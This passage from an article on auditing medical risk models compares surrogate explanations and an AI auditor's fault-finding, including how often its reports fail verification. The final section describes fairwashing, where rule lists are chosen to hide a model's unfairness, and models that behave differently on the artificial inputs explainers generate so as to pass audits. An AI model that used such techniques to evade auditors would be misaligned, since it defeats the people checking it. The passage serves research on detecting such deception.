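| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 |

Neural networks were the hardest to describe, although Liu and Yang had expected the trees to be hardest. For a patient with a 50 percent risk, a gap of 0.269 is a difference of nearly 7 percentage points.

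Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of which were products. They were about three times as long as the analyst's 42-term surrogates and left 2.4 percent of the variation unexplained, compared with 4.1 percent. Length may not be the only reason for the difference, because Astra could choose its terms after querying the model, whereas the analyst used the same form for every model. A 42-term surrogate with better-chosen interactions might have left less variation unexplained.

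The analyst's surrogate also shows that fidelity is a poor guide to whether an explanation reveals faults. It had an R² of at least 0.90 on every model, but it could not express any of the eight planted subgroups because neither of its two interactions corresponds to one.

### Which faults the audits found

Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so it found 23 of 24 faults, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 80 to 99 percent. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted fault was the first problem on the list.

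For one of these faults, Liu and Yang reversed the effect of unconsciousness in a set of gradient-boosted trees, which changed the predictions for only 1 percent of patients. The average change was 3.85 in log-odds, enough to turn a 90 percent risk into 16 percent. All three runs found the fault, even though a surrogate that missed it would lose at most about 1 percentage point of fidelity, measured by predicted class. An auditor who can choose the inputs can switch "unconscious" on and off and see the effect, however rare the condition is among patients. Testing combinations of features takes more work, but 25 features have only 300 pairs and 2,300 triples.

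The missed fault was a reversed effect of visuospatial disorder in a logistic regression, where such a reversal only changes the sign of one weight. It was the smallest reversal, turning an average effect of 0.29 into -0.29. Astra's surrogates for the logistic regressions were almost perfect, so they probably included the wrong sign, but none of the three runs reported it as a problem. The reader of a faithful formula still has to notice when part of it contradicts medical knowledge.

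A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 faults. They knew the three kinds of fault when they wrote it and gave it a list of ten established risk factors, whereas Astra had no list and devised its own search. An early version of the script still found no planted subgroups in a trial on simulated outcomes, and they had to improve its search before the real test.

Astra knew from the prompt which kinds of problem to look for, and this may have mattered. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), none of the explanations tested helped people detect a planted false cue in an image classifier unless they already knew which cue to suspect. Liu and Yang acknowledge that their study can't show what Astra would find without such a hint.

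### Why most problem reports failed the check

Besides the planted faults, Astra reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of its reports against the models, and 655 (60 percent) failed the check. They had expected at most 10 percent to fail.

The check tested whether the reported effect was present on average and was at least 0.25 in log-odds. Many of Astra's reports described smaller steps, or effects on only one kind of patient. Liu and Yang therefore sorted the failures again after seeing the results, so the categories in the three right-hand columns are less reliable than the original check.

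| Kind of report | Checkable | Passed | Real but too small | True for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports accurately described small steps. Boosted trees and explainable boosting machines predict in steps by design, and Astra listed about 20 problems per run for them, compared with 1.5 for the logistic regressions. Even a correct list of every step isn't much help to a hospital deciding whether a model is safe to use.

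The reports about direction were much worse. Astra found the planted reversal in 21 runs, so at least 21 of the 22 reports that passed must describe planted reversals. Nearly all its other claims that a risk factor pointed the wrong way therefore failed, and 62 of them described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. The first problem listed passed the check in 6 of those runs and wasn't in the model in 11. Checking the first problem with further queries would therefore remove many false alarms, but not all.

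A report can describe a model accurately and still be wrong about patients. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, but only 11 percent of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent of randomly chosen pairs. The models had learned a lot of noise, and Astra's reports included it.

### Describing the model or describing the fault

The 128-term surrogates are far longer than any explanation that people have used successfully in experiments. Liu and Yang say that a clinician couldn't read one at a glance. They didn't test whether a clinician could use one, or ask anyone to find the faults from the surrogates alone. Astra had both its formula and unlimited queries, so its success rate doesn't measure how useful the formula was.

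The fault reports, by contrast, were short. One of them, "Recent aspirin and visible infarct: risk too low by 1.0", has two literals. A formula that describes only the fault can be small even when an accurate description of the whole model is not.

*UNMASK* takes this approach with text classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose short Boolean expressions for superficial patterns in the training texts, such as the presence of a negation. They kept the patterns associated with a particular label, then edited texts to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning that mattered for the task. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the edits confirmed that the classifier BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. These included biases that earlier researchers had documented. The expressions did not have to reproduce the classifiers'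 other decisions.

The errors of a short surrogate can still help an auditor find a fault. Liu and Yang's script compares each model with a simple sum of separate effects and looks for groups of patients where the two differ most. A planted subgroup stands out because the simple sum can't represent it. A longer surrogate that fitted the subgroup would match the model there, so the auditor would have to find the fault among the surrogate's terms.

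### Networks with known content

Real models have irregularities of their own, so nobody knows all their faults. In an earlier study, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks on simulated patients, using true relationships they had written themselves. Some networks learned a planted relationship, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes 6, and others had none. Astra had a tool for running calculations on these networks, the largest of which had 38,401 weights. It found the relationship every time in 39 runs on networks that contained one, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on the others.

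Another network was trained on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4 percent of the patients. Astra found this subgroup almost exactly in all six runs, three using only queries and three that also had access to the weights. In six runs on a network trained on correct records, split the same way, it raised one false alarm.

Two scripts searched the errors of a simple additive surrogate for the same subgroup, women farmers over 70. One tried every combination of up to three yes/no conditions with an optional age limit, and found the subgroup in less than a second. The other fitted a small decision tree, which chooses one condition at a time, and returned patients with an extreme laboratory value instead.

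In the same study, Astra produced a surrogate with the opposite pattern to formula A when it had to read the weights of a 353-weight network without running any code. The surrogate's R² was only 0.41, but it gave the planted threshold about 90 percent of its true strength. A surrogate with poor overall fidelity can therefore still correctly describe the one relationship an auditor cares about.

### Small exceptions

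Rare exceptions have been difficult for other auditors too. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions, including some that return random values in a small part of their range. An agent based on GPT-4 could miss these parts, which could cover as little as 2 percent of the tested range, so a description that ignored one could still be right about the other 98 percent. The agent failed to describe 48 percent of all the functions adequately. GPT-4 is several generations behind Astra, so that failure rate is out of date, but a small exception is still easy to miss because a description can be mostly right without it.

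In the radiotherapy study, Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, read the networks' weights without running any code. It named the fault in all 15 networks where the researchers had hidden a whole rule or shifted a threshold, but in only one of the three with the narrow exception. When it could make up to 150 queries but not see the weights, it again found the exception in one of the three. Nusrat and Nusrat could detect all three by comparing hundreds of thousands of decisions with the exact protocol, which few auditors have. This worked because networks without a planted fault made at most three errors on the same requests.

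Claude had even more trouble clearing healthy networks, and reached an unforced, correct verdict on only two of five. An auditor that can't reliably recognise a healthy network is of limited use for approving one, even if it finds many faults.

### Explanations chosen to hide a fault

So far the auditor has wanted to find the fault. A company that supplies its own explanation may want the opposite. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, searched for short rule lists that agree with an unfair model but look fairer. Their search minimised

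(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λ · number of rules,

where unfairness is the difference between two groups in how often they get the favourable prediction. On the Adult table, a random forest predicted a high income for men more often than for women, with a gap of 13 percentage points. The chosen rule list agreed with the forest on 90.8 percent of people and had a gap of 5.8 points. An auditor who saw only the rule list would have underestimated the unfairness by more than half.

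A surrogate that is much less faithful for some groups than for others is one warning sign, but not proof, because honestly built surrogates also have such gaps. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports gaps of up to 13.5 percentage points between a subgroup's fidelity and the average.

Auditors who send their own queries don't depend on the company's explanation, but a model can still mislead them. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) describes models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the artificial inputs that many explainers generate. Astra also constructed its own inputs, so a model built this way might have passed its audit. The paper's test, which uses only the model's outputs on real records, detected every such deception.
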